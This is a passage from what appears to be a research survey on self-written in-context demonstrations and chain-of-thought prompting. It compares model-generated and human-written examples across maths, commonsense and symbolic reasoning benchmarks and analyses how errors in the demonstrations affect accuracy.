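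More recently, *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made it easier to see what the model's own solutions contribute by varying only who wrote the solutions to random GSM8K training questions. One version used the dataset's solutions. The other used solutions that the tested model wrote after "Let's think step by step" and that reached the correct final answer. This second method, called reinforced in-context learning, needs labels but no human-written reasoning. The paper reports accuracies with eight demonstrations, averaged over ten draws.

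| Model | Phrase only | Dataset solutions | Model's own correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 86.1% | 73.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.9% | 86.4% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.4% | 79.8% | 82.0% |

The models' own solutions beat the dataset's for all three models, by as much as 12.5 points for Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that adapting to the style of the dataset's solutions distracts the model from the problem. But the phrase on its own scored within 0.6 points of the self-written demonstrations, so those demonstrations mainly avoided a loss that the dataset's solutions caused.

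Their results also show how much the grading method can distort such comparisons. Given one dataset example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a script looked for the dataset's answer format, but the same solutions scored 86.9% when a second prompt asked the model to state the final answer.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Observation to Intervention* that reinforced in-context learning also helped on most sets of word problems. With Llama-3-8B, it beat human-written demonstrations by 1.6 to 5.2 points on GSM8K, SVAMP and three sets of GSM8K variations. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.5 to 4.6 points higher than those demonstrations on four of the five sets and 0.1 lower on the hardest.

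On competition problems, the effect varies widely between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, had each model attempt the training questions five times and used three random attempts with correct answers as demonstrations. On MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, Gemma-4-E4B rose from 67.7% with a step-by-step prompt to 77.9% with these demonstrations. Qwen3-8B fell from 83.2% to 79.8%, and Ministral-3-8B from 87.5% to 68.1%. Since every demonstration had a correct answer, wrong answers can't explain Ministral's 19-point loss.

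They also tested methods in which the model revises its own instructions after studying its attempts. One of them, GEPA, reviews failures and rewrites the prompt, keeping the versions that do best on different examples. On MATH500, GEPA changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +3.5 points compared with its starting prompt. Across five benchmarks and three models, the best of three such methods was significantly better than both a step-by-step prompt and demonstrations in only 5 of 15 cases.

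### Commonsense and social reasoning

On SocialIQA, no context that the model wrote itself did better than the phrase "Let's think step by step". Generated demonstrations lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 56.3%, a loss too big to attribute to chance. A general instruction from dataset questions lowered it to 61.5%, and adding demonstrations to that instruction lowered it further, to 47.5%. The best result in Yang and colleagues' experiment was 72.5%, from five labelled examples without any reasoning.

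The instruction helps to explain this. In one SocialIQA question, Riley is the most popular student in the school, and the model has to choose what others will want to do next. The general instruction is to analyse the situation, consider the context and eliminate unlikely answers. This doesn't give the model a procedure to carry out, as an arithmetic instruction would, but correct labels show which of several plausible answers the dataset's creators preferred.

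The ToMi results are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues added "unknown" as a third option, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. On ToMi-2, several prompts scored close to 20%, which suggests a systematic mistake. The instruction from dataset questions raised the score to 71.0%. The same kind of instruction scored only 52.0% on ToMi-1, which is supposedly easier, and 28.0% there when the prompt also contained demonstrations.

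The ToMi-2 instruction recommends using information about where somebody moved the object. In the example that Yang and colleagues print, Mason leaves the room before Alexander moves an onion from a chest to a crate, and the question is where Mason thinks Alexander will look. Mason didn't see the move, so the answer should be the chest, but the instruction points towards the crate. The instruction may have improved the score through a shortcut that works on many of the sampled questions, rather than through better reasoning about beliefs. This matters because ToMi-2 accounts for nearly all of retrieval's lead in the overall average.

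On science questions from ARC, SEC beat the phrase alone by 2.8 points with GPT-3.5 and 6.0 with GPT-4. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from more than 50 subjects, the phrase lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.7% to 60.5%, while SEC with rationales raised it to 71.4%. Human-written examples with rationales reached 69.6%. The answers to these exam questions, unlike those in SocialIQA, don't depend on the annotators' judgment, so a model that knows the subject can write useful examples.

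Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts*, measured more directly what correct labels add. They took 500 questions from each dataset and retrieved four of them for each test question. In one version, all 500 had correct answers. In another, only 100 did, and the model had answered the other 400 itself with the help of those 100.

| Model and dataset | Zero-shot | 400 of 500 answers from the model | All answers correct |
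|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ARC-Challenge | 74.6% | 80.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-3.5, SocialIQA | 74.0% | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-3.5, Financial PhraseBank | 57.5% | 76.0% | 91.2% |
| Llama-2-13B, ARC-Challenge | 52.0% | 66.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, SocialIQA | 55.3% | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, Financial PhraseBank | 65.4% | 77.6% | 87.2% |

Correct labels added at most 2.4 points on ARC and SocialIQA, which is within the margin of error for their 500 test questions. They added 15.2 and 9.6 points on Financial PhraseBank, where models classify the sentiment of financial news. Those labels depend partly on conventions, such as what counts as neutral, that a model can't reliably work out by itself.

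The effect is smaller for classification in other languages. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports that human-labelled examples in the prompt beat model-written ones by around 4% in languages with little or moderate training data, and by around 2% in languages with a lot of it. Results with human-labelled examples also varied less.

Using more examples can partly make up for their lower quality. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), one example with an automatically written explanation did worse than one with a human explanation, but five examples with automatic explanations, which are much easier to obtain than five human ones, did best of all. Model-written and retrieved examples can also complement each other. To find relations between people, places and other entities in a text, *Structured Semantic Information Helps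 Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) combines model-written sentences, which stay close to the examples provided, with more varied sentences retrieved from unlabelled text.

Demonstrations may no longer help recent models much with questions about everyday knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, Ye and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.9% when it answered directly, 79.5% with human-written demonstrations and 80.3% with its own rationales that had reached the correct answer. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several documents, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that demonstrations from successful attempts made almost no difference for two of three models but raised the third, Ministral-3-8B, from 23.1% to 27.1%.

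### Symbolic tasks

Coin Flip has the widest range of results among the tasks that follow a fixed procedure. In the generating condition, demonstrations alone lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 63.0% and an instruction alone lowered it to 74.6%, but using both raised it to 100%.

One likely cause of the loss with demonstrations is that the model answers its own examples zero-shot. If it gets each one right 81.2% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right in only 0.812⁵, or about 35%, of the prompts. The same calculation applies to questions from the dataset, yet demonstrations retrieved from there scored 99.0%. The difference may be due to chance, because the retrieving condition uses the same five demonstrations for every test question, so any mistakes in them can lower the score on the whole dataset.

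The instructions written for single questions can also be wrong. In one problem, Bill flips the coin, Santos does not, and Roxy and Randi both do. The model's plan lists the order of the flips as "Bill, Santos, Roxy, Randi" and applies a flip for each person. Four flips leave the coin heads, but the three actual flips leave it tails.

When the prompt contains both an instruction and demonstrations, the model has condensed the instruction from all five examples, so the instruction is more likely to include the general rule for flips. This would explain the perfect score, although Yang and colleagues did not test the condensed instruction without the demonstrations in a way that would separate their effects. The instruction from dataset questions also includes this rule, and scored 99.0% on its own.

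Shuffled Objects shows the same pattern less clearly. Zero-shot chain of thought scored 62.1%, and all three kinds of context in the generating condition scored lower. The single-question instruction was lowest, at 44.8%. The general instruction from dataset questions, which describes how to update the arrangement after each swap, scored 68.5%. On Last Letters, generated demonstrations had the highest score, 89.5%, but the scores from 84.8% upwards are too close to rank. The single-question instruction was again lowest, at 75.9%.

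Instructions thus seem most useful when one procedure solves every question in the dataset. Similarly, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that, across their datasets and models, their methods for revising instructions helped less when the model's mistakes were more varied (a correlation of −0.5). A model can write one correction for a mistake it makes repeatedly, but it has trouble finding a general lesson in many unrelated mistakes.

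Yasunaga and colleagues tested analogical prompting on five BIG-Bench tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo. The model wrote three examples for each test question. They compared this with using three human-written examples with rationales.

| Task | Phrase only | Human-written examples | Self-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 67.6% | 68.4% | 75.2% |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 35.2% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
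| Temporal sequences | 44.8% | 58.0% | 57.6% |
| Reasoning about coloured objects | 61.6% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Formal fallacies | 55.6% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| Average | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.2% |

Self-written examples scored at least 3 points higher than the phrase on every task and 7.3 points higher on average. The scores are all multiples of 0.4%, which is consistent with 250 questions per task. With that many questions, the 4.1-point average lead over human-written examples is slightly larger than its margin of error, but the difference on any single task is inconclusive.

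Self-ICL with direct answers lost 22 points on Temporal Sequences with text-davinci-003. Here, self-written examples gained almost 13 points on the same task, but with a different model and with reasoning included in the examples. The task requires working through a timetable, so examples that give only the answers may encourage the model to guess.

Ye and colleagues report losses on similar tasks, even though they had checked the answers in their self-written demonstrations.

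| Task and model | Phrase only | Human-written | Self-written, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date Understanding, Llama-3-8B | 70.8% | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Date Understanding, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Object Counting, Llama-3-8B | 73.2% | 86.0% | 77.6% |
| Object Counting, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Word Sorting, Llama-3-8B | 52.8% | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| Word Sorting, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0% | 29.2% | 22.0% |

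These self-written demonstrations answered questions from DROP, a reading comprehension dataset with many passages about historical events, while the human-written ones came from the tasks themselves. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from the mismatch between datasets and not from who wrote the rationales. The same problem appears on two other tasks. With checked demonstrations from CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 scored 43.6% on Ruin Names, which is about humorous changes to the names of films and bands, compared with 53.6% with the phrase alone and 64.0% with human-written examples. On Sports Understanding, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, it scored 74.8%, about the same as with the phrase alone and 12 points lower than with human-written examples.

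The mismatch doesn't explain everything, since both models also did worse on DROP itself with their own rationales than with human-written ones. Llama-3-8B lost 1.5 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6.5.

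## How errors in self-written content reach the answer

The appendix of *Auto-ICL* contains two faulty pieces of self-written context. The first is in the prompt that GPT-3.5-turbo condensed into its general instruction for GSM8K. One question there is about Charlie, who had 10 stickers, bought 21, got 23 for his birthday, gave 9 away and used 28 on a greeting card, which leaves him with 17. But the rationale below the question adds up pennies, nickels, dimes and dollar bills to get $45.00 in Brady's piggy bank.

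Brady doesn't appear in the sticker question, so the rationale must belong to another question. A script may have mismatched the two during the experiment, or Yang and colleagues may have mismatched them when preparing the appendix. The printed instruction is still sound. A summary of five rationales mostly keeps what they have in common, and the only possible trace of the coins is a step about converting units. If the prompt had used the same question and rationale as a demonstration, it would have contained the mismatch.

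The second fault is in a plan for a single question. Carly makes cupcakes and brownies for a class of five people, who get two treats each. The number of brownies is 2 less than three times the number of cupcakes. How many cupcakes did she make? With c cupcakes, the total is c + (3c − 2) = 10, so 4c = 12 and c = 3. The model's plan was roughly this:

1. Set up an equation that relates cupcakes to brownies.
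2. Solve it to find the number of brownies.
3. Use that to find the number of cupcakes.
4. Double the number of cupcakes to get the total number of treats.
5. Divide that total by 10 for the number of cupcakes per person.

Step 2 is impossible as written, because the relation between cupcakes and brownies has many solutions without the total of 10. Step 3 should produce the answer, but the plan continues. Step 4 gives 6 treats instead of 10, and step 5 gives 0.6, which happens to be the correct number of cupcakes per person (3/5) but is not the answer to the question. A model that follows the plan to the end answers 0.6 instead of 3, though it could also notice the problem and stop at step 3. Yang and colleagues don't show the answer that followed the plan, so it is unclear whether the fault led to a wrong answer.

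They do suggest that a wrong label in a self-written demonstration may not matter much, and cite a well-known experiment on classification.

### Random labels in classification

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 labelled examples and then replaced each label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used each model in two ways and count the results as 12 models.

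Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels still worked much better than no demonstrations. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, although it lost nearly 10% on classification.

Other changes did more damage. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere, scores fell by 3 to 16 points for most of the models they tested this way. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Their explanation is that demonstrations mainly show what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to format them, and that the model has already learned in training how to match a text to a label.

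This explanation doesn't transfer easily to maths problems with rationales. Qin and colleagues point out that classification has a short list of possible answers, while the answer to a maths problem can be any number, so the demonstrations have no list to convey. Also, if a prompt labels a positive film review "negative", it contains a mistake but no steps that lead to it. A wrong rationale includes steps that the model can repeat on the test question, as it did with the chef's potatoes in the Auto-CoT experiments.

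Min and colleagues limited their claim to classification and multiple choice. They guessed that correct outputs may also be unnecessary when the model generates text, but they left the question open. This is hard to test fairly because the outputs have to be wrong while still looking typical of the task.

Min and colleagues cite *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), which found that systematically reversing labels substantially lowers classification accuracy. In their own data, GPT-J scored nearly 14 points lower on Financial PhraseBank with random labels. On the same dataset, GPT-3.5 scored 15.2 points higher with correct labels than with mostly model-written ones.

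In *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022), pairing a question with the rationale of a different question lowered accuracy significantly, while wrong equations did less harm than expected. This agrees with the Auto-CoT paper, where shuffling the rationales among the demonstrations more than halved accuracy. A rationale that belongs to a different question would therefore be a worse fault in a demonstration than an arithmetic error.

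The number of faulty demonstrations matters too. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) confirms that wrong rationales do little harm on some tasks, but on GSM8K and a date task, the harm grew with the number of faulty demonstrations. With 40, accuracy was half as high. Self-written prompts usually have three to eight demonstrations, which are rarely all wrong, so the typical loss should be much smaller.

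### Errors about the test question itself

A wrong answer in a demonstration belongs to another question, so the model can't simply copy it, but a plan for the test question can contain the answer. The plan for the story about Ava and the asparagus, for instance, ended with "bathtub", which was correct. A wrong answer in the same place would probably be hard for the model to ignore.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested this by supplying models with reasoning about the question they had to answer. Corrupting the final step, which stated the answer, lowered accuracy from 82% to 29%, while corrupting the previous step had no measurable effect. In a test on 150 commonsense questions, the model repeated the wrong answer from the supplied reasoning 76% of the time. It solved only 9% of those questions without any reasoning in the prompt, so a stronger model might repeat the wrong answer less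 often.

This evidence suggests that the cupcake plan is less likely to cause a wrong answer than it appears. The plan describes a wrong last step but doesn't state a number, so the model still has to do the calculation and may reject 0.6 cupcakes as a wrong answer.

### Counting mistakes by hand

Li and colleagues took 20 right and 20 wrong answers that GPT-3.5 gave to GSM8K questions with SEC, and checked the five self-written examples in each prompt.

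| Wrong examples out of five | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3–4 | 3 | 7 |
| All five | 3 | 6 |

All five self-written examples were correct in 65% of the cases where the final answer was right, but in only 10% of the cases where it was wrong. A difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

Li and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so these percentages don't show how often a prompt with correct examples leads to a right answer. SEC's accuracy on GSM8K was 77%. If the 40 cases are representative, all five examples are correct for 0.77 × 0.65 + 0.23 × 0.10, or about 52% of questions. By the same estimate, the model answers about 96% of those questions correctly, and about 57% of the other questions.

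Among questions with at least one wrong example, accuracy shows no sign of falling further as the number of wrong examples grows. By the same calculation, it is about 40% with one or two wrong examples and 63% with five, but the counts are too small for either figure to be reliable.

One reason may be that many of the mistakes are superficial. Li and colleagues divide them into four types:

- Answer extraction errors, where the solution is right but the script that cleans up the answer spoils it. In one case, the examples asked for the latest time to start cooking. The model worked out 5:20 pm for a lasagna, and the script reduced this to "20".
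- Computation errors, where the equation is right but the arithmetic is wrong.
- Question errors, where the problem lacks information or contradicts itself. In one example, David scored 21 goals and Peter scored half as many, so the model rounded 10.5 goals up to 11.
- Logical errors, where the reasoning is wrong. In one example, Tom has 35 crayons, Lily has 50, and a box holds 8. The question asks how many boxes they need together. The model divided only Lily's crayons by 8 and answered 7, but 85 crayons need 11 boxes.

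This scheme counts only logical errors as fundamental. The distinction makes sense, because a model can copy the method from an example without copying a minor mistake in it.

A model can get wrong answers in its own examples and still answer the question correctly. In one question, Bill's father saw Halley's Comet at 30, and Bill saw it for the second time at three times that age. The comet returns every 75 years, and the model had to find how old Bill was the first time. Three of the five examples it wrote for itself had wrong answers. In one, it set up 3 × 35 = 76 + x and got x = 3 instead of 29. In the other two, it got 90 instead of 34 and 205 instead of 145. For Bill, it wrote the same kind of equation, 3 × 30 = 75 + x, and correctly got 15. The errors did no harm here because the equations in those examples were right.

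Li and colleagues later checked 20 more right answers, for a total of 40. In 15 of these cases, at least three of the five examples were wrong. When they disregarded superficial errors, only 4 such cases remained. In 2 of those, the model's reasoning about the test question was also wrong, and it reached the right answer by luck. The model therefore reasoned correctly despite mostly having fundamentally wrong examples in only 2 of the 40 cases.

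This suggests that logical errors are the harmful ones, but Li and colleagues don't report the same count for wrong answers. If logical errors were rare in those cases too, the type of error would explain little.

Their marking also isn't perfect. One of the cooking examples has a pizza that takes 25 minutes to prepare, 15 to bake and 5 to cool, and has to be ready at 7:30 pm. The model answered 7:05 pm and Li and colleagues marked the reasoning as correct, but the right time is 6:45 pm. (They also print a question about ice cream above a solution about basketball scores, so mix-ups like the one with the stickers do happen when authors prepare an appendix.)

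For analogical prompting, Yasunaga and colleagues checked 50 right and 50 wrong answers, half of them from GSM8K and half from MATH.

| Self-written examples | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 6 | 10 |
| Relevant, with incorrect solutions | 9 | 12 |
| Relevant and correct | 35 | 28 |

The difference is in the same direction as for SEC but much smaller (70% against 56%), and could be due to chance. More than half of the failures followed examples with nothing wrong in them. Only 12 of the 50 wrong answers followed relevant examples with incorrect solutions, so correcting those solutions could have prevented at most about a quarter of the failures.

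### Hard questions produce both bad examples and bad answers

Neither count shows that bad examples cause bad answers. If a question is hard for a model, the model will often get it wrong with any prompt. It will also make more mistakes when it writes examples that resemble the question, so wrong examples and wrong answers appear together even if the examples have no influence on the answers.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the examples have no effect whatsoever. On an easy question, the model answers correctly 95% of the time and writes five correct examples 70% of the time. On a hard question, the rates are 40% and 10%. The share of right answers that follow five correct examples is then

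(0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 52%

and for wrong answers it is

(0.05 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.10) / (0.05 + 0.60) ≈ 15%

This is most of the gap that Li and colleagues found, and it comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions.

Comparing questions of similar difficulty can reduce the problem. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for another purpose. They took 20 questions that GPT-3.5 solved with its own examples but not with human-written ones, and 20 that it solved with human-written examples but not with its own. The two groups should be roughly similar in difficulty, since the model solved each question with one prompt and failed with the other. All five self-written examples were correct for 5 questions in the first group and 2 in the second. This gap is smaller than the original 13 to 2 and well within chance. Much of the original gap therefore probably reflects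 difficulty, although such a small sample can't exclude a real effect of the examples.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) addresses difficulty more directly, but for a related kind of error, a wrong first step in the model's reasoning about the test question. It judges the first step by the answer the model gives from that step alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the first step led to a wrong answer. The drop was 43% on difficult questions and 33% on easy ones, so difficulty doesn't account for all of it. But difficulty may still explain part of the drop within each group, since each contains easier and harder questions, and errors in a first step may not affect the answer in the same way as errors in a demonstration.

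### Replacing the answers in the examples

To find out whether the examples matter, researchers have to change them while keeping the test questions the same. Qin and colleagues did this after finding that relevant examples led to lower accuracy on maths than random ones.

In their hand check for MATH, 62% of the relevant examples and 86% of the random maths problems had been correct. They also had a version that asked for problems "n/a" to the test question, meaning not applicable, and 72% of those were correct. The prompts for MATH used three examples. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are correct is

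- 0.62³ ≈ 24% for relevant examples
- 0.86³ ≈ 64% for random ones

So about three quarters of the prompts with relevant examples would contain at least one mistake, compared with about a third of the others.

Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. In the SEC counts, all five examples were correct for about 52% of questions. If mistakes were independent, each example would have to be correct about 88% of the time to produce that figure, and all five would be wrong for only about 3 questions in 100,000. By the same estimate as before, all five were actually wrong for around 18% of questions. Five variations on one question tend to be wrong together, so the real chance of three correct examples is probably higher than 24%, and the chance that all three are wrong is probably also higher than it would be if mistakes were independent.

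In the main experiment, the model wrote the examples and the answer in a single output, so Qin and colleagues could not edit the examples before the model answered. They then put the examples in a new prompt and tested three versions. One kept the examples unchanged, one used answers from GPT-4, which were mostly correct, and one replaced the answers with random numbers. GPT-3.5 answered the test questions with each version.

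| Dataset and examples | Unchanged | GPT-4's answers | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, relevant | 37.0% | 44.4% | 36.0% |
| MATH, not applicable | 39.8% | 41.2% | 38.0% |
| MATH, random | 39.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| GSM8K, relevant | 71.2% | 75.2% | 70.0% |
| GSM8K, not applicable | 73.8% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K, random | 72.0% | 75.6% | 68.4% |

GPT-4's answers helped in every row. On MATH, the gain was 7.4 points for relevant examples, 62% of which had been correct, 1.4 points where 72% had been correct, and 0.8 points where 86% had been correct. The gain was larger where fewer examples had been correct, as one would expect if mistakes in the examples lower accuracy. The test questions are the same in each row, so their difficulty can't explain this pattern. If every score comes from 500 questions, as in the main experiment, the margin of error for a difference between two scores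 is about 6 points. The gain for relevant examples would then be slightly larger than the margin of error, and the other two gains would be much smaller than it.

Qin and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the key factor and relevance is not, but their table partly contradicts this. With GPT-4's answers, the score on MATH was 44.4% for relevant examples and 40.0% for random ones, so relevance may well help once the answers are right. There was no such difference on GSM8K.

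In the last column, random numbers lowered accuracy with relevant MATH examples by just 1 point, which is also puzzling if correct answers are so important. An answer in these prompts normally includes the worked solution. GPT-4 probably rewrote the solutions too, whereas the random numbers may have replaced only the final results. If so, much of the 7.4-point gain could come from better solutions by a stronger model, and the final numbers may hardly matter. A cleaner test would compare correct and incorrect solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote for the same examples.

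The small effect of random numbers also contrasts sharply with the Auto-CoT paper's finding that shuffling answers did more damage than shuffling questions or rationales. The older model used in that paper, text-davinci-002, apparently imitated the mismatch between rationale and answer, while GPT-3.5-turbo seems to have mostly ignored it.

Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with Llama-2-70B. When the examples were relevant, replacing the model's own answers with GPT-4's raised accuracy from 56.2% to 60.8%, and replacing them with random numbers lowered it to 53.2%. But when the examples were random, random numbers did slightly better than the model's own answers (59.6% against 58.6%).

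### Biology questions and a hand-checked set

Biology questions worked better as examples on GSM8K than relevant word problems did, in all three samples of 500 questions. This may be because examples about photosynthesis can't contain a wrong calculation for the model to copy. Examples on any topic except maths, such as how to bake chocolate chip cookies, scored 76.3%, compared with 75.3% for biology.

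It is less clear that biology examples help at all. Qin and colleagues left out zero-shot chain of thought, so we can't tell from their experiment whether biology examples raised accuracy or relevant ones lowered it. In Yasunaga and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 75.8% on GSM8K with no examples. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, but this one is consistent with biology examples having no effect and relevant ones doing harm.

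On the five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, relevant examples did best, averaging 63.2%, and questions of other types did worst, averaging 56.4%. The gap was widest on Temporal Sequences, at 60.0% against 44.3%. The relevant examples were about as similar to the test questions as they had been in maths, so greater similarity can't explain the result. Qin and colleagues didn't check how many of these examples were correct. The reason may be that these tasks, unlike school word problems, have an unusual format, which a relevant example demonstrates even if its answer is wrong. That would fit Min and colleagues' findings.

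If mistakes are the problem in maths, checking the examples should help. Qin and colleagues had the model write a few random maths problems, verified the answers by hand, and used this fixed set for every test question. They did the same with biology questions.

| Examples | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | MATH, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, Llama-2-70B | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, new for each question | 71.5% | 33.3% | 45.1% | 69.5% |
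| Random maths, new for each question | 75.1% | 36.3% | 50.9% | 72.6% |
| Fixed maths set, checked by hand | 75.7% | 36.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| Fixed biology set, checked by hand | 77.9% | 34.9% | 56.1% | 76.8% |

The checked maths set scores 3.5 to 10.4 points higher than relevant examples in every comparison, and it requires much less generation because the model writes it only once. With GPT-3.5, it scores only 0.6 and 0.5 points higher than unchecked random problems. Such a small gain is plausible because most of the random problems were already correct.

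The larger gains with Llama-2 likely came from putting the examples in a separate prompt, which can account for the whole gain. Checking the examples may have added nothing. Llama-2 scored 45.1% when it wrote and used its relevant examples in a single output. When Qin and colleagues moved those examples to a new prompt without correcting them, it scored 56.2%, slightly higher than the 55.5% it scored with the checked maths set, which was also in a separate prompt.

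Two smaller tests changed the problems in the fixed set. Repeating one correct problem several times lowered GPT-3.5's average over GSM8K and MATH from 56.3% to 55.0%, so some variety seems useful. Basing the problems on five training-set questions, and checking them again by hand, gave an average of 56.1%, about the same as with random problems.

### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that a demonstration is useful. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, altered the questions in demonstrations while keeping every answer correct. For sentiment analysis, they used pairs like "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labeled positive, and the same sentence with "can't", labeled negative.

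They define correctness and usefulness separately. Let g be the rule that gives the right answer for each input. A demonstration (xᵢ, yᵢ) is correct if

yᵢ = g(xᵢ)

Its utility is the amount by which it reduces the error rate R on the test questions:

Uᵢ = R(D without demonstration i) − R(D)

where D is the full set of demonstrations. The first condition depends only on the demonstration itself. The second also depends on the other demonstrations and on the test questions, so a correct demonstration can have a negative utility.

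On SST-2, a film review task, the prompt had 32 demonstrations and an explicit instruction to classify sentiment. When Qiu and colleagues replaced all 32 with altered versions, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. As a control, they replaced demonstrations with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." Accuracy fell only slightly, so the larger drops were not simply due to the models failing to identify the task.

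Their explanation is that a model infers more from its demonstrations than the task. If most of them reverse the apparent sentiment with a negation, the model may treat reversal as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary reviews. They describe the prompt as a mixture

P = (1 − ρ)P₀ + ρP₁

where P₀ stands for ordinary examples, P₁ for altered ones, and ρ is the share of altered ones. As ρ increases, the model's expectations shift away from the questions it will actually face. Qiu and colleagues present this as a way of thinking about the problem and not as a full account of what happens inside the model.

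The position of the altered demonstrations also affected the score. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations altered, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% when the altered ones were in random positions and 58.1% when they came last, closest to the test question.

In reasoning tasks, the losses were smaller. For logic puzzles, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises, but kept the reasoning and the answer. On the hard puzzles, these were the results:

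| Model | No demonstrations | Original | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

Of these four models, only Llama-3.1-8B ended up below its score without demonstrations. Two others that Qiu and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B, also did, but they had already scored lower with the original demonstrations than with none. For maths, the researchers added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles, and tested only the Llama-2 family. Only the 7-billion-parameter model got clearly worse on complex problems, but the 70-billion-parameter model did too on simple ones.

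The altered sentiment examples barely affected the accuracy of the largest recent models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, but the smaller versions still lost some accuracy. The effect is therefore mainly a concern for small or older models. Qiu and colleagues also chose the alterations themselves, and a model that writes its own examples is unlikely to produce 32 negated reviews.

Self-written examples can also share a pattern that the test questions lack. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined, correct examples that preceded a wrong answer were usually too easy or not similar enough to the test question. On HumanEval, the examples were mostly correct even when they did harm. In prompts where adding a second example broke a program that had worked with one, 13 of the 14 examples were correct, compared with 21 of 26 in prompts where it fixed a program.

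Yasunaga and colleagues sorted the 28 failures in which the examples were relevant and correct. In 12 cases the gap between the examples and the test question was too big, for instance because the question was harder. In 8, the model followed one example too closely and went in the wrong direction. The other 8 had unrelated causes, such as slips in the final calculation.

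## Checking self-written demonstrations before they are used

Qin and colleagues checked their fixed set of examples by hand, which is feasible for a handful but not for thousands. Automatic checks differ mainly in what they require. The least demanding only compare the model's answers with each other, while others need known correct answers or an environment that reports whether a task succeeded.

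### Agreement between repeated answers

An answer is more likely to be right if a model keeps reaching it when asked the same question several times. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called consistency-based self-adaptive prompting (COSP). The method needs a set of unlabelled questions, and the paper's experiments used the test questions.

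1. Ask each question seven times with "Let's think step by step", with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Keep only the rationales that lead to the most common answer, and drop obviously bad ones, such as arithmetic rationales without numbers.
3. Score each remaining rationale by how much the seven answers disagree and how much the rationale repeats itself.
4. Choose five demonstrations with low scores, one at a time, with a penalty for resembling those already chosen.
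5. Put the five before each test question, ask seven more times, and take the most common of all 14 answers.

The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log 7

Here p(a) is the share of the seven answers that equal a. H is 0 if all seven agree and 1 if they all differ. If five answers are 19 and two are 27, H is about 0.31.

The penalty for repetition is a response to failures like these from Google's PaLM-62B. The model had to work out how much money Henry has after starting with 11 dollars, getting 18 more and spending 10. Given a correct demonstration, it answered 19. Given a demonstration that was also correct but stated each step several times, it wrote "He had 11 dollars" over and over. A third demonstration reached the correct answer of 16 bad carrots but then kept halving the number until it got to 0, and the model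 did the same with Henry's 19 dollars.

The next table shows average accuracy on four arithmetic and two commonsense datasets. Every method used 14 answers per question and took the most common one.

| Model | Zero-shot with the phrase | Auto-CoT | COSP | Five human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-62B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
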